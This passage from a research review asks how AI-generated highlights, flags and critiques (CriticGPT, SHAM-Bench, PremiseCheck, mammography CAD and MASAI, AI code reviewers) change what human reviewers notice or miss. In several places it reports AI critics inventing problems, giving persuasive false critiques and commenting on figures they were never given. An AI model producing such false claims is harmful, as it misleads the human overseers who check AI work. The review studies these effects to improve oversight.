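In another experiment, bilingual crowd workers checked 50 English translations of Portuguese texts, 20 of which contained serious planted errors. Ten of these errors reversed the meaning of a sentence by changing a word or two, such as "benefits" to "harms". Workers who saw highlights found significantly more of the reversals. They did not reliably find more of the other ten errors, such as invented or untranslated passages, which were easier to notice.

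Participants rated the highlights as useful, but some complained of many false flags, and others worried that relying on the highlights alone could make them "less aware of errors hidden in non-highlighted texts". The experiment can't show whether they were right to worry, because Briakou and colleagues did not report separate results for the errors that the highlights missed. Participants did better overall with the highlights, so any loss of awareness was smaller than the benefit, at least for these errors.

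### Poor highlights in crowd work

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, varied how often highlights were helpful. Their 1,337 crowd workers answered simple questions about documents, such as whether a scientific abstract described technology for online social interaction or whether a product review was about a book. The highlights directed attention in a similar way to flags, but they marked text that might help answer the question, so they weren't flags in the sense used here.

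Workers saw either no highlights or highlights that were useful on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents. Even when every highlight was useful, workers were not significantly more accurate than those who had none. Poor highlights did harm in some tasks. For the book reviews, workers whose highlights were useful on 33% of the documents were less accurate than every other group, including the workers whose highlights were never useful.

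Ramírez and colleagues think that workers given useless highlights learned to ignore them. People searching for letters in Moher's study did something similar when the circle was usually in the wrong place. Highlights of mixed quality may be harder to handle, because a worker just helped by one highlight has some reason to trust the next.

Good highlights did save time. In a version of the task with more documents on each page and useful highlights on 83% of them, the typical decision took 13 seconds instead of 23, and accuracy stayed the same. The workers presumably read less of the unhighlighted text, which they could do safely because one sentence was enough to answer the question. Someone looking for errors can't safely skip text, because one correct sentence doesn't mean the rest of the document is correct.

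The researchers also found that workers spent only one to five seconds longer on long documents than on short ones, even though the long ones had more than three times as much text. They suggest that people may rely more on highlights as documents get longer. If so, highlights could narrow reviewers' attention more in a 30-page report than in the single passages that most of these experiments used.

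### Text written by language models

Most experiments with highlights in AI-written text have not tested narrowing. *HoT* (2025), for example, has a language model highlight the facts in a question that support its answer, and the matching facts in its reasoning. The 63 students who checked answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions worked faster with the highlights. Unlike flags, which mark possible errors, these highlights mark evidence for an answer. A student who checks only the highlighted facts could easily miss that the model ignored another relevant fact.

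The medical summaries that Bedi and colleagues tested come closer to real review work, but that experiment couldn't measure narrowing either.

Benchmarks indicate how much a current checker would leave for people to find. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tests whether software can highlight hallucinations, which are passages that the source material doesn't support. A detector that prompts a language model marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 passages that people had labelled as hallucinations, or 74.9%. GPT-5.4 sorted the 2,524 misses by cause and attributed 64% to mistakes by the human labellers. If that is right, the detector missed only about 900 real hallucinations and its recall was about 89%. But this depends on one language model's judgment that people were wrong and another model was right, so recall may be lower.

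Either figure is well above the 50% at which underlining broke even in the dictation experiment. But the genuine misses were mostly subtle, such as claims that went slightly beyond the source or details it didn't mention. A reviewer would have to read closely to notice these, so even a modest drop in care could matter more than it does for a misheard word.

The detector also often marked the wrong amount of text. When it marked too little, its highlights were on average 31 words shorter than the passages people had labelled. A reviewer who corrected only the highlighted words would leave part of the hallucination in the document.

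## AI-written critiques and the effect of false ones

Unlike a highlight, a critique contains a claim that the reviewer has to accept or reject. To check the claim that a total in a 30-page report doesn't match the table on page 12, the reviewer only has to compare two numbers.

Critiques can also report problems that a highlight would convey badly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes a case where an AI reviewer was the only reviewer to notice that a paper mentioned both "no passivation" (no protective layer) and a protective parylene coating. Neither phrase looks wrong by itself, so highlighting either one would have told a reader very little.

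Critiques save effort only if checking a claim is easier than finding the problem, which *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) openly assumes. This assumption usually holds for true critiques but not always for false ones. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a review comment complaining that a paper tested its method only on Gopher, a language model the public couldn't use, when an appendix reported results with a publicly available model. A reviewer can confirm a wrong sum in seconds but may have to search the whole document to refute a claim that something is missing.

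### Eight critiques of a summary

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to imitate human-written critiques. Their contractors read passages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, each with a short summary of one topic in the passage, and listed as many flaws in the summary as they could. Some had no help, while others saw up to eight AI-written critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could copy any into their list with one click.

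Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading. Their writers had hidden a flaw in each one and later judged which of the contractors' criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | No critiques shown | Critiques shown |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid and "novel" criticisms per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

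The critiques clearly helped people find the hidden flaw, but they also led people to write more criticisms overall. The share of valid criticisms barely changed, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

It is less clear whether people with critiques still found flaws of their own. The number of "novel" criticisms, which seem to be those about flaws other than the hidden one, rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Some of these may also have been copied from the model's critiques.

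Across all the summaries, people who saw the model's critiques wrote about 15 criticisms for every ten that unaided people wrote. About ten of those 15 were copied from the model and five were their own. They kept looking for flaws, but contributed about half as many criticisms themselves as unaided people did. This doesn't necessarily mean that their search narrowed, because the model had already listed some of the flaws they would have found.

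The instructions may have encouraged narrowing, though. The researchers told contractors to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and having eight critiques could make a quick look seem sufficient. In an earlier trial, people took 6.3 minutes whether they saw no critiques or eight, even though those with eight had more to read and listed more flaws. Those with eight may have spent less time on the passage, or the critiques may have saved as much time as they took to read.

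Saunders and colleagues published the critiques they showed people, the criticisms people wrote and the hidden flaws. These data should be enough to compare how often people found the hidden flaw with and without critiques, for the misleading summaries where none of the eight critiques mentioned it. The paper does not report that comparison.

### CriticGPT and the pre-filled critique

Two years later, OpenAI researchers tried the idea on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticise programs that ChatGPT had written. Contractors had planted subtle bugs in much of its training material. CriticGPT quotes a piece of the code, comments on it, and moves on to the next.

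The contractors who reviewed the code had a median of five years' experience with Python. Working without help, they spent about 50 minutes on each program and caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did. The researchers attribute this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

Contractors who had help started with CriticGPT's critique filled in as their own draft. They often left its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own.

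Other contractors then judged the critiques without knowing who had written them:

- Critiques by people working with CriticGPT were more comprehensive than those by people alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own.
- People working with CriticGPT included fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did alone, but more than people working without it.
- On bugs that had arisen naturally, judges preferred the joint critiques to unaided people's critiques 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided people's 62.8% of the time.

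The contractors seem to have mostly filtered the model's comments. If they had also searched as well as they did alone, the joint critiques should have been more comprehensive than the model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model catches 70% of bugs, a person catches 40%, and their misses are unrelated. A person who keeps all the model's correct comments and searches as usual should end up with 82% of the bugs.

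That extra gain did not appear, for at least three possible reasons. Contractors may have searched less once they had a list. The remaining bugs may have been too hard for them to find. Or the contractors may have deleted enough correct comments to cancel out the bugs they added to the list.

McAleese and colleagues compared whole critiques, counting bugs found by the model and bugs found by the contractor equally, so their experiment can't show whether the pre-filled draft narrowed the contractors' search. Detecting that would have required comparing how often contractors found the bugs CriticGPT missed, with and without its draft.

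### Answers that someone had already called flawless

CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of them weren't code. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, people reread the answer with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reread "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

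This is good evidence that critiques bring overlooked problems to people's attention, but the effect is not necessarily fourfold. The 24% covers only answers where CriticGPT claimed a problem, whereas the 6% comes from rereading without that selection. If CriticGPT had claimed a problem in a quarter of the answers, the downgraded ones would have been 6% of the total, the same as without it. The paper does not report how often it claimed one. The researchers also had no independent record of which answers were truly bad, so some of the 24% may have been good answers that people downgraded because of a persuasive false critique.

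In another of their experiments, the task had a right answer. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, without running the code. Showing them an AI-written critique of each solution did not reliably help. The researchers suspect that their critic, an early version, couldn't find the bugs either.

Half of the programs in this experiment were correct, so any critique claiming that one of those would fail was false. The critiques did not make people reliably worse at choosing, but true critiques may have helped some people while false ones misled others, which the average would not show. Saunders and colleagues had run into a similar problem when they asked people to choose the better of two answers. Human-written critiques made people more accurate, but the gain from AI-written ones was too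 small to distinguish from chance.

### Longer critiques find more bugs and invent more

A critic that lists more possible problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include problems that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that models that reported nonexistent bugs more often also caught more real ones, and they compared this to the trade-off between recall and precision.

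They built a method called Force Sampling Beam Search to control how far CriticGPT went in either direction:

1. The software forces CriticGPT to begin a new comment by quoting part of the code, and generates four versions of what follows.
2. A second model, trained to predict which critiques contractors would prefer, scores the four versions. The software keeps the best two.
3. It forces another comment onto each of these and repeats the process for four rounds, which produces 28 critiques of various lengths.
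4. It picks the critique with the highest value of (quality score) + (length bonus) × (number of quoted passages).

The length bonus controls the tradeoff between a critique's quality and its number of comments. Suppose one critique has two comments and a quality score of 1.0, another has five comments and a score of 0.4, and each comment quotes one passage. With a bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6.

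The researchers used four settings that gave an average of two, three, four or five comments. More comments made the critiques more comprehensive but added invented problems and trivial complaints. People working with CriticGPT produced fewer spurious claims than the model would have at the same level of comprehensiveness, so having a person delete comments helps even if the person adds little.

McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting is best for the people using it. Recall and precision alone can't determine this, because the answer depends on what reviewers do with the extra comments. Five comments are better than two if reviewers delete the bad ones quickly and keep reading the code, but two could be better if five convince them that the review is complete or use up the time they would have spent reading.

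### What a false critique can do

A reviewer may accept a false critique. The CriticGPT experiment gives some evidence of this, because people who started from CriticGPT's drafts submitted more invented problems than people who started from scratch. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that the company's trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated critiques, but doesn't give a rate. The code reviewers who kept 89% of GPT-4's comments may have accepted some false ones too.

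CriticGPT's review of a short program that encrypts messages shows why false comments can be hard to spot. One comment warned that the code imported a library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library. Another warned that the code threw away a tag that proves nobody has altered the message. The paper says that at least one of these comments is false but doesn't say which. Both sound expert, and someone who doesn't know the library would struggle to judge them.

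AI reviewers can also criticise material they were not given. *CoCoReviewBench (2026)* gives cases where they commented on figures in scientific papers without having received the figures. It also found that reviews by several strong systems, including GPT-5.2, resembled human opinions labelled as incorrect more closely than other human reviewers' opinions did. If false critiques resemble mistakes that people already make, reviewers may find them especially plausible.

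Even a critique that the reviewer rejects takes time to refute, which leaves less time for everything else. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale (2026)* reports a survey about AI reviews at a large AI conference. Some respondents complained of factual errors and of the extra work that long reviews made for authors and other reviewers, while others valued the reviews for catching technical mistakes that people had missed. The survey didn't measure the time anyone spent, and neither the CriticGPT experiment nor Saunders's measured it separately for false and true critiques.

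Reviewers who have seen several false critiques may also stop believing the true ones, which could cancel most of the software's benefit. Suppose the software flags 38% of errors, and a reviewer catches 50% of errors unaided, 85% of flagged errors and 45% of unflagged ones. With the software, the reviewer catches about 60% of all errors. If false critiques make the reviewer dismiss more of the true ones, so that they catch only 60% of flagged errors, the total falls to about 51%, almost the same as without the software.

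The evidence from human reviewers that false critiques lead people to reject true ones is indirect. Many reviewers in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews? (2026)* ignored the feedback, but they mainly complained that it was vague, generic and shallow, not that it was false. The translation annotators accepted fewer AI marks after the software made an obvious mistake, but it had missed an error, not invented one. Neither result shows how many false critiques it takes before people start rejecting true ones, or whether their trust recovers.

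Finally, a false critique can draw attention away from a real error. The prescribing experiment comes closest to testing this, since students missed many more dangerous medicines when an alert wrongly warned about a safe one. But those alerts concerned lists of medicines, and it is less clear what happens when a reviewer reads a paragraph-long argument about one part of a program and the real bug is elsewhere.

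A critique can be right that something is wrong but blame the wrong thing. Suppose a program fails because of a rounding error, but a critique blames a missing check. A reviewer who accepts the critique correctly rejects the program but asks the programmer to fix the wrong line, so the rounding error remains. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that research on helping people supervise AI has mostly checked whether judges reach the right verdict, with much less attention to whether they find the true flaw. Judged by the verdict alone, this reviewer would count as a success. Their collection includes arguments of this kind about Python programs, written by language models and checked by experts. They tested AI models on these arguments, but the same material could be used in an experiment with people.

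A planned experiment should measure acceptance more directly. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence (2026)* describes a randomised pilot study with 50 students from one laboratory. Each student will complete a review that can't be changed afterwards, then either receive AI feedback or continue without it for the same amount of time. The researchers will count the major problems students find, the false major concerns they raise, and how often feedback changes a correct judgment for the worse. Equal time is a sensible precaution, because any gain could otherwise come from the extra minutes. But students will see the feedback only after reviewing the paper themselves, so the study can't show how a critique affects a first reading.

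### How good AI critiques are now

The effect of critiques on reviewers depends on how often the critiques are right, and recent tests suggest they are still not right very often. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written material, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had language models from early 2026 review them. The best single reviewer, GPT-5.4, found 38.4% of the errors on average, and 28.6% of its comments matched a planted error.

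Each piece contained five planted errors, so a person reading a typical GPT-5.4 review would see about two of them, along with perhaps five other comments. Song counted every comment that didn't match a planted error as false, even if it described a real problem already in the piece, so the true precision is probably higher than 28.6%.

Two reviews together found more errors than a single review. A review by the model that had written the material and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the first model. This was the best of several pairings, the lowest of which found 44.7%. It was also not reliably better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The material was in Korean and many of the first model's reviews were in English, so the automatic marking may have missed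 some of its correct comments.

The two reviewers also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 96 of the 150 errors between them, but they found 85, leaving 65 for anyone who checked the material after them.

Severity labels gave little help in deciding which comments to check first. The reviewers from other developers labelled 70.0% of their correct comments "major" or "critical", but also 54.7% of their false ones. Some false comments came from gaps in a reviewer's knowledge, typically claims that a feature or tool didn't exist when it apparently did. Newer models may well do better on all these measures, but people can't easily tell from a comment's tone whether it is correct.

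PremiseCheck is software meant to check critiques before a person reads them. It splits a comment into separate claims, such as "the paper tests only one model", checks each one against the paper, and gives the comment the score of its weakest claim. Its developers collected 9,267 review comments, written by people and AI, on 217 scientific papers. Experts had already judged these comments. In the reviews of language-technology papers, 4.8% of the comments contained a factual error about the paper.

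It is a weak detector. Given one false comment and one sound one, it rates the false one as more suspicious 63% to 69% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5, which reads the whole paper for every comment, does about as well.

The scores can still help someone decide where to look. In the language-technology reviews, false comments were two to three times as common among the 5% to which PremiseCheck gave the highest suspicion scores as among comments in general, though only about 10–14% of those flags were right. Reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper would reveal a factual error for 40% of the papers that had one. PremiseCheck also shows which claim the paper may contradict, so there is less to check. But a reviewer who trusts the comments it doesn't flag could still accept false ones.

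AI code reviewers make a similar mistake with other software. Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that language models dispute a tool's false alarms far more often than its false assurances that code is safe.

### Missing content

A highlight can't mark a fact that a document leaves out. If a discharge summary omits a patient's allergy, a checker could highlight the allergy in the patient's records, but that only helps a reviewer who also reads the records. A reviewer who reads only the summary needs a written critique that points out the omission.

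Most of the critiques that Saunders and colleagues showed to contractors were about omissions from the summaries, and people's lists of flaws also grew most in that category. But omissions were unusually easy to define in this task, because the software had the full passage and a question that specified what the summary should cover.

Song's reviewers had much more trouble finding missing functions than factual errors. Reviewers from other developers found 35–58% of the factual errors, but 14–21% of the missing functions even when they could read the original request for the material.

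Giving the software a list of things to look for helps somewhat. Fox and colleagues had a language model list the facts in a consultation transcript and check whether each one appeared in the clinical note. The version that did all of this in one step detected 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. A version that checked each fact separately detected 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms, and its flags named the missing fact. Both failed when the note mentioned the fact elsewhere, for example when a doctor's conclusion referred to an examination result that the examination section no longer recorded.

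Critics can also wrongly report that something is missing, like the test in the complaint about Gopher. False claims that a paper leaves something out were one of the two main kinds of factual error in the language-technology reviews that PremiseCheck's developers studied. These may take the most work to refute of any false critiques, because the reviewer has to search the whole paper. The search could help the reviewer find other errors if it takes them through pages they would otherwise have skimmed. But a reviewer looking for one test isn't reading for other errors, so they could still miss a wrong total on those pages.

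## Deployed flagging systems in mammography and code review

Most reviewers in the experiments so far were new to the software. Field data come from reviewers who have used a system for months or years and whose misses can harm someone. The errors they look for are also much rarer than in most experiments. Radiologists in the German screening programme read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

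Field data have two weaknesses. Without planted errors, researchers don't know how many there were to find. They also seldom assign the software at random, so users and non-users may differ in other ways that affect what they miss. Unknown errors are less of a problem in mammography, because many missed cancers grow until a doctor finds them. Researchers can link screening records to cancer registries and count those later diagnoses as misses. They can rarely trace a software bug as reliably to the review that missed it.

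### How computer-aided detection spread

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists were using it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

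Early evidence in favour of computer-aided detection (CAD) came largely from tests on selected images. In a typical 2003 test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had looked normal at screening. Cancer appeared in 31 of the women before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists called back 42.1% of the women with cancer, up from 32.2% without it, and 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%. The software had marked something on 82% of the healthy women's mammograms.

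More than a quarter of the women in that test had cancer, but in ordinary screening only about five in 1,000 do. If the same changes occurred there, radiologists using CAD would find about one more cancer and call back about 140 more healthy women for every 2,000 women screened. The test images were unusually hard, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

### The American cohorts

The first large studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) in everyday use were discouraging. Fenton and colleagues followed American mammography clinics from 1998 to 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that a 2011 follow-up study found that radiologists using CAD called back more healthy women without catching more cancers. But these studies included older film mammograms and radiologists who were still learning to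 use CAD.

Lehman and colleagues studied only digital mammograms, taken between 2003 and 2009. Their data covered 625,625 mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists. Cancer registries showed that 3,159 of the women received a diagnosis within a year of screening.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Cancers caught (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
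| Healthy women not called back (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity among the same 107 radiologists | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Across all 271 radiologists, the small differences in the table could be due to chance. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the result, so inexperience with CAD doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

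CAD did seem to help radiologists find more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts (1.2 per 1,000 mammograms with CAD, compared with 0.9 without it). Radiologists using CAD did not find more invasive cancers.

The most worrying result is that the same 107 radiologists missed 16.7% of cancers with CAD and 10.4% without it. Because each radiologist is compared with themselves, differences in skill can't explain the gap. However, these radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's average cancer rate, those would include about 230 cancers, so the gap amounts to about 15 cancers. The result was only just statistically significant, and Lehman and colleagues urge caution because it comes from a subgroup.

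### Narrowing, false marks and selection

Narrowing could explain why the 107 radiologists missed more cancers with CAD. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion without calcium deposits to be abnormal if CAD had not marked it. But the cohort results don't separate the cancers CAD marked from those it didn't, so radiologists could also have missed more because they dismissed correct marks.

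Radiologists had good reason to dismiss marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even on the most optimistic view, CAD would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Including the cancers that radiologists would have found anyway, fewer than one mark in 300 would be on a cancer.

If radiologists dismissed CAD's marks, that would explain why CAD didn't help, but it wouldn't so easily explain why CAD might have done harm. Radiologists who simply ignored the marks should have done as well as they would have without them, like Moher's participants when the circles were usually wrong.

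The two findings may be compatible, because Moher's unreliable circle also missed most of the targets, whereas CAD's developers reported that the software marked most cancers. A radiologist could learn that nearly all marks are false and still believe that an unmarked breast is probably healthy. Radiologists would then get little help from the marks and false reassurance from unmarked breasts. Nobody has tested this explanation on the cohort data.

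Selection could also explain the result. Clinics may have used CAD on harder images, and most of the 107 radiologists used it nearly all the time, so their few readings without it may have come from unusual clinics or patients. Among women whose mammograms were read with CAD, 73% had been screened about a year earlier, compared with 58% of the others. A cancer that has had only a year to grow is likely to be smaller and easier to miss. The researchers adjusted for this and for age, but they lacked breast density data for 40% of the mammograms read without CAD.

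The cohorts are therefore good evidence that CAD brought American patients little or no benefit, but weak evidence about why.

### The Swedish trial of modern AI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) avoided the problem of selection by randomly assigning 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Gommers also led the Dutch eye-tracking experiment.

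*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes a process in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
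| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work, and that most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), according to epocrates, a medical reference service. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which radiologists called back 2.2% of those screened with AI and 2.0% of those screened without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had false alarms.

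Interval cancers are the most important outcome for judging whether flags narrow radiologists' attention. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. If radiologists had badly neglected the places that the software left unmarked, interval cancers should have risen. Instead, HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports rates that work out to about 82 women with interval cancers when AI was used and 93 when it was not. The trial was designed to show that AI was not worse, and the difference is too small to show that it was better.

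Some narrowing could still have occurred, because interval cancers reflect the whole system. According to Lund University, the software both decided how many radiologists read each mammogram and marked places to check. Sending the second radiologist to the riskiest mammograms could have raised detection even if the marks did nothing or did some harm. To isolate the effect of the marks, the trial would have needed a third group with the same scores and division of work but no marks.

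The software's misses were also concentrated among the cancers that are hardest to find. In the comparison of software versions, the version that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the other 55% of interval cancers, with a reassuring score beside the image. Some of those cancers were probably invisible at the time, even to a careful reader.

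Another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided the risk of AI marks narrowing radiologists' search by hiding the AI's results from them. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software acted as an independent third reader that could send a case to group discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that reading by all three was better than conventional reading. Unlike MASAI, this arrangement doesn't reduce the radiologists' reading work.

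### AI reviewers in software projects

Software companies' logs record who commented on each pull request (a code change submitted for review). These logs show how human comments changed after a company added an AI reviewer, but they provide much less information about bugs that everyone missed.

The largest drop in human comments comes from Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams and ran its own AI reviewer for a year. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared 43,633 pull requests where the AI had commented with 42,981 where it hadn't. People wrote an average of 2.87 comments on the first group and 4.45 on the second. The difference could partly reflect which pull requests the AI commented on, but the company-wide average also fell after the wide rollout (p = 0.013).

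Tantithamthavorn and colleagues treat the fall in human comments as a lighter workload for reviewers. That would be right if the AI had raised the same points first, but it seldom did. On 1,468 earlier pull requests, the AI matched a human comment in both place and meaning at least once on only 7%. Programmers may instead have fixed other problems while responding to the AI, before a colleague looked, or reviewers may have read less carefully. Counting comments can't distinguish between these explanations.

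Results at Beko, a home appliance company, were mixed. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied three projects before and after they adopted an AI reviewer:

| | Human comments per pull request before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Project 2 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The changes were statistically significant in the first two projects but not overall. Reviewers had written so few comments to begin with that the figures are weak evidence of how carefully they read. But one developer warned of the risk of narrowing, saying that reviewers might assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

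Evidence from public projects is similarly unclear. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared people who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with people who had not yet done so. Comments per pull request rose by about 14%, but the count may include the AI's own comments.

Some code now gets no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,574 pull requests written by people, in projects that also received AI-written ones. People reviewed only 31% of them. Of those that got any review, 53% were reviewed only by AI. The researchers had no earlier period for comparison, so they can't say how many of these a person would previously have read.

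None of these studies compares human comments on AI-flagged lines with human comments elsewhere, so they can't show whether people now comment only where the AI has. Studies of whether programmers act on AI comments measure how useful the flags are, not what reviewers overlook around them. One example is Sun, Kuang and colleagues' *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), which covered more than 22,000 comments.

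### Bugs that escape review

One of these field studies, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), also looked for signs that more bugs were getting through. It followed a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, as its staff adopted AI coding tools. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68% and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

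The AI reviewer probably wasn't the main cause. Pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved twice as many changes without comment. Reviewers seem to have kept up their detailed reviewing and run out of time for the rest, which would have happened even if the AI's comments had no effect on their attention.

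This didn't seem to cause obvious failures at the company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

These are weak measures of missed bugs. A team undoes a change only after someone notices it is broken, and a subtle bug or security hole can go unnoticed for much longer than two weeks. The company was also producing far more code, so the number of undone changes could rise while their share fell. He and colleagues found that the number per developer did rise. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

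## Experiments that vary how flags are shown

Companies that buy a checker usually can't change its accuracy, but they can choose when its flags appear and what reviewers see. Several experiments have varied these choices while keeping accuracy the same. The mammogram experiments had no group that worked without flags, so they can show that one arrangement is better than another but not that either avoids narrowing.

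### When flags appear

Software can show its flags from the start (concurrent flags), only when the reviewer asks for them (on-demand flags), or only after the reviewer has completed a pass (second-look flags). *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared all three in two experiments with 20 students each. After a short training session, the students read 1,000 mammograms under each of two arrangements. Kunar had pasted a cancer into 100 of them.

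A red box marked the cancer on 60 of those 100 images and marked the wrong place on 20. The other 20 had no box. Boxes also appeared at random places on 225 of the 900 healthy images, so the flags had a recall of 60% and a precision of about 20%.

One experiment compared concurrent boxes, which were shown from the start, with boxes on demand. In the on-demand version, students gave an answer and could then ask to see the software's result. They asked on only 34% of images, and not reliably more often when there was a cancer than when there wasn't. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% with concurrent boxes, mainly because they often didn't ask for boxes that would have marked the cancer. But they raised fewer false alarms, at 17% compared with 30%.

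Some students were probably rushing. Kunar excluded one who answered most of the on-demand images in under a fifth of a second, and discarded 14% of the remaining answers as too fast or too slow. More motivated reviewers might request marks more often. The students in Drew's experiment, who did no worse with on-demand marks, earned points for good results. But Kunar reports that radiologists in a study by Hupse and colleagues also made limited use of on-demand marks, although they detected masses better with them than with automatic ones.

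In the other experiment, students always gave a first answer without the software's result, then saw the image again with it and could change their answer. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes were there from the start, and raised no more false alarms. The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was on the cancer, students missed more of them with a second look (11%) than with boxes from the start (6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer. The two methods did not differ reliably on images with no box.

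The overall gain may be smaller than it looks. The 21% and 29% appear to be simple averages across the three kinds of image, although three times as many cancers had a correct box as a misplaced one. If so, counting every cancer equally gives about 17% and 20%.

It is also unclear whether the students found the extra cancers. They spent about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.3 seconds on the first, so they can't have searched much the second time. Kunar suggests that they trusted the box to have caught something they had missed. But the box was in the wrong place, and the students answered only "present" or "absent" without pointing to the cancer, so some of their right answers may have come from believing a false flag. A contract reviewer who did this would correct a sound clause and leave the faulty one.

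A further objection is that reviewers may search less carefully the first time if they know flags are coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than they did without the software. Kunar found fewer misses with a second look than with concurrent boxes, but that doesn't answer the objection, because nobody in Kunar's experiment worked without the software.

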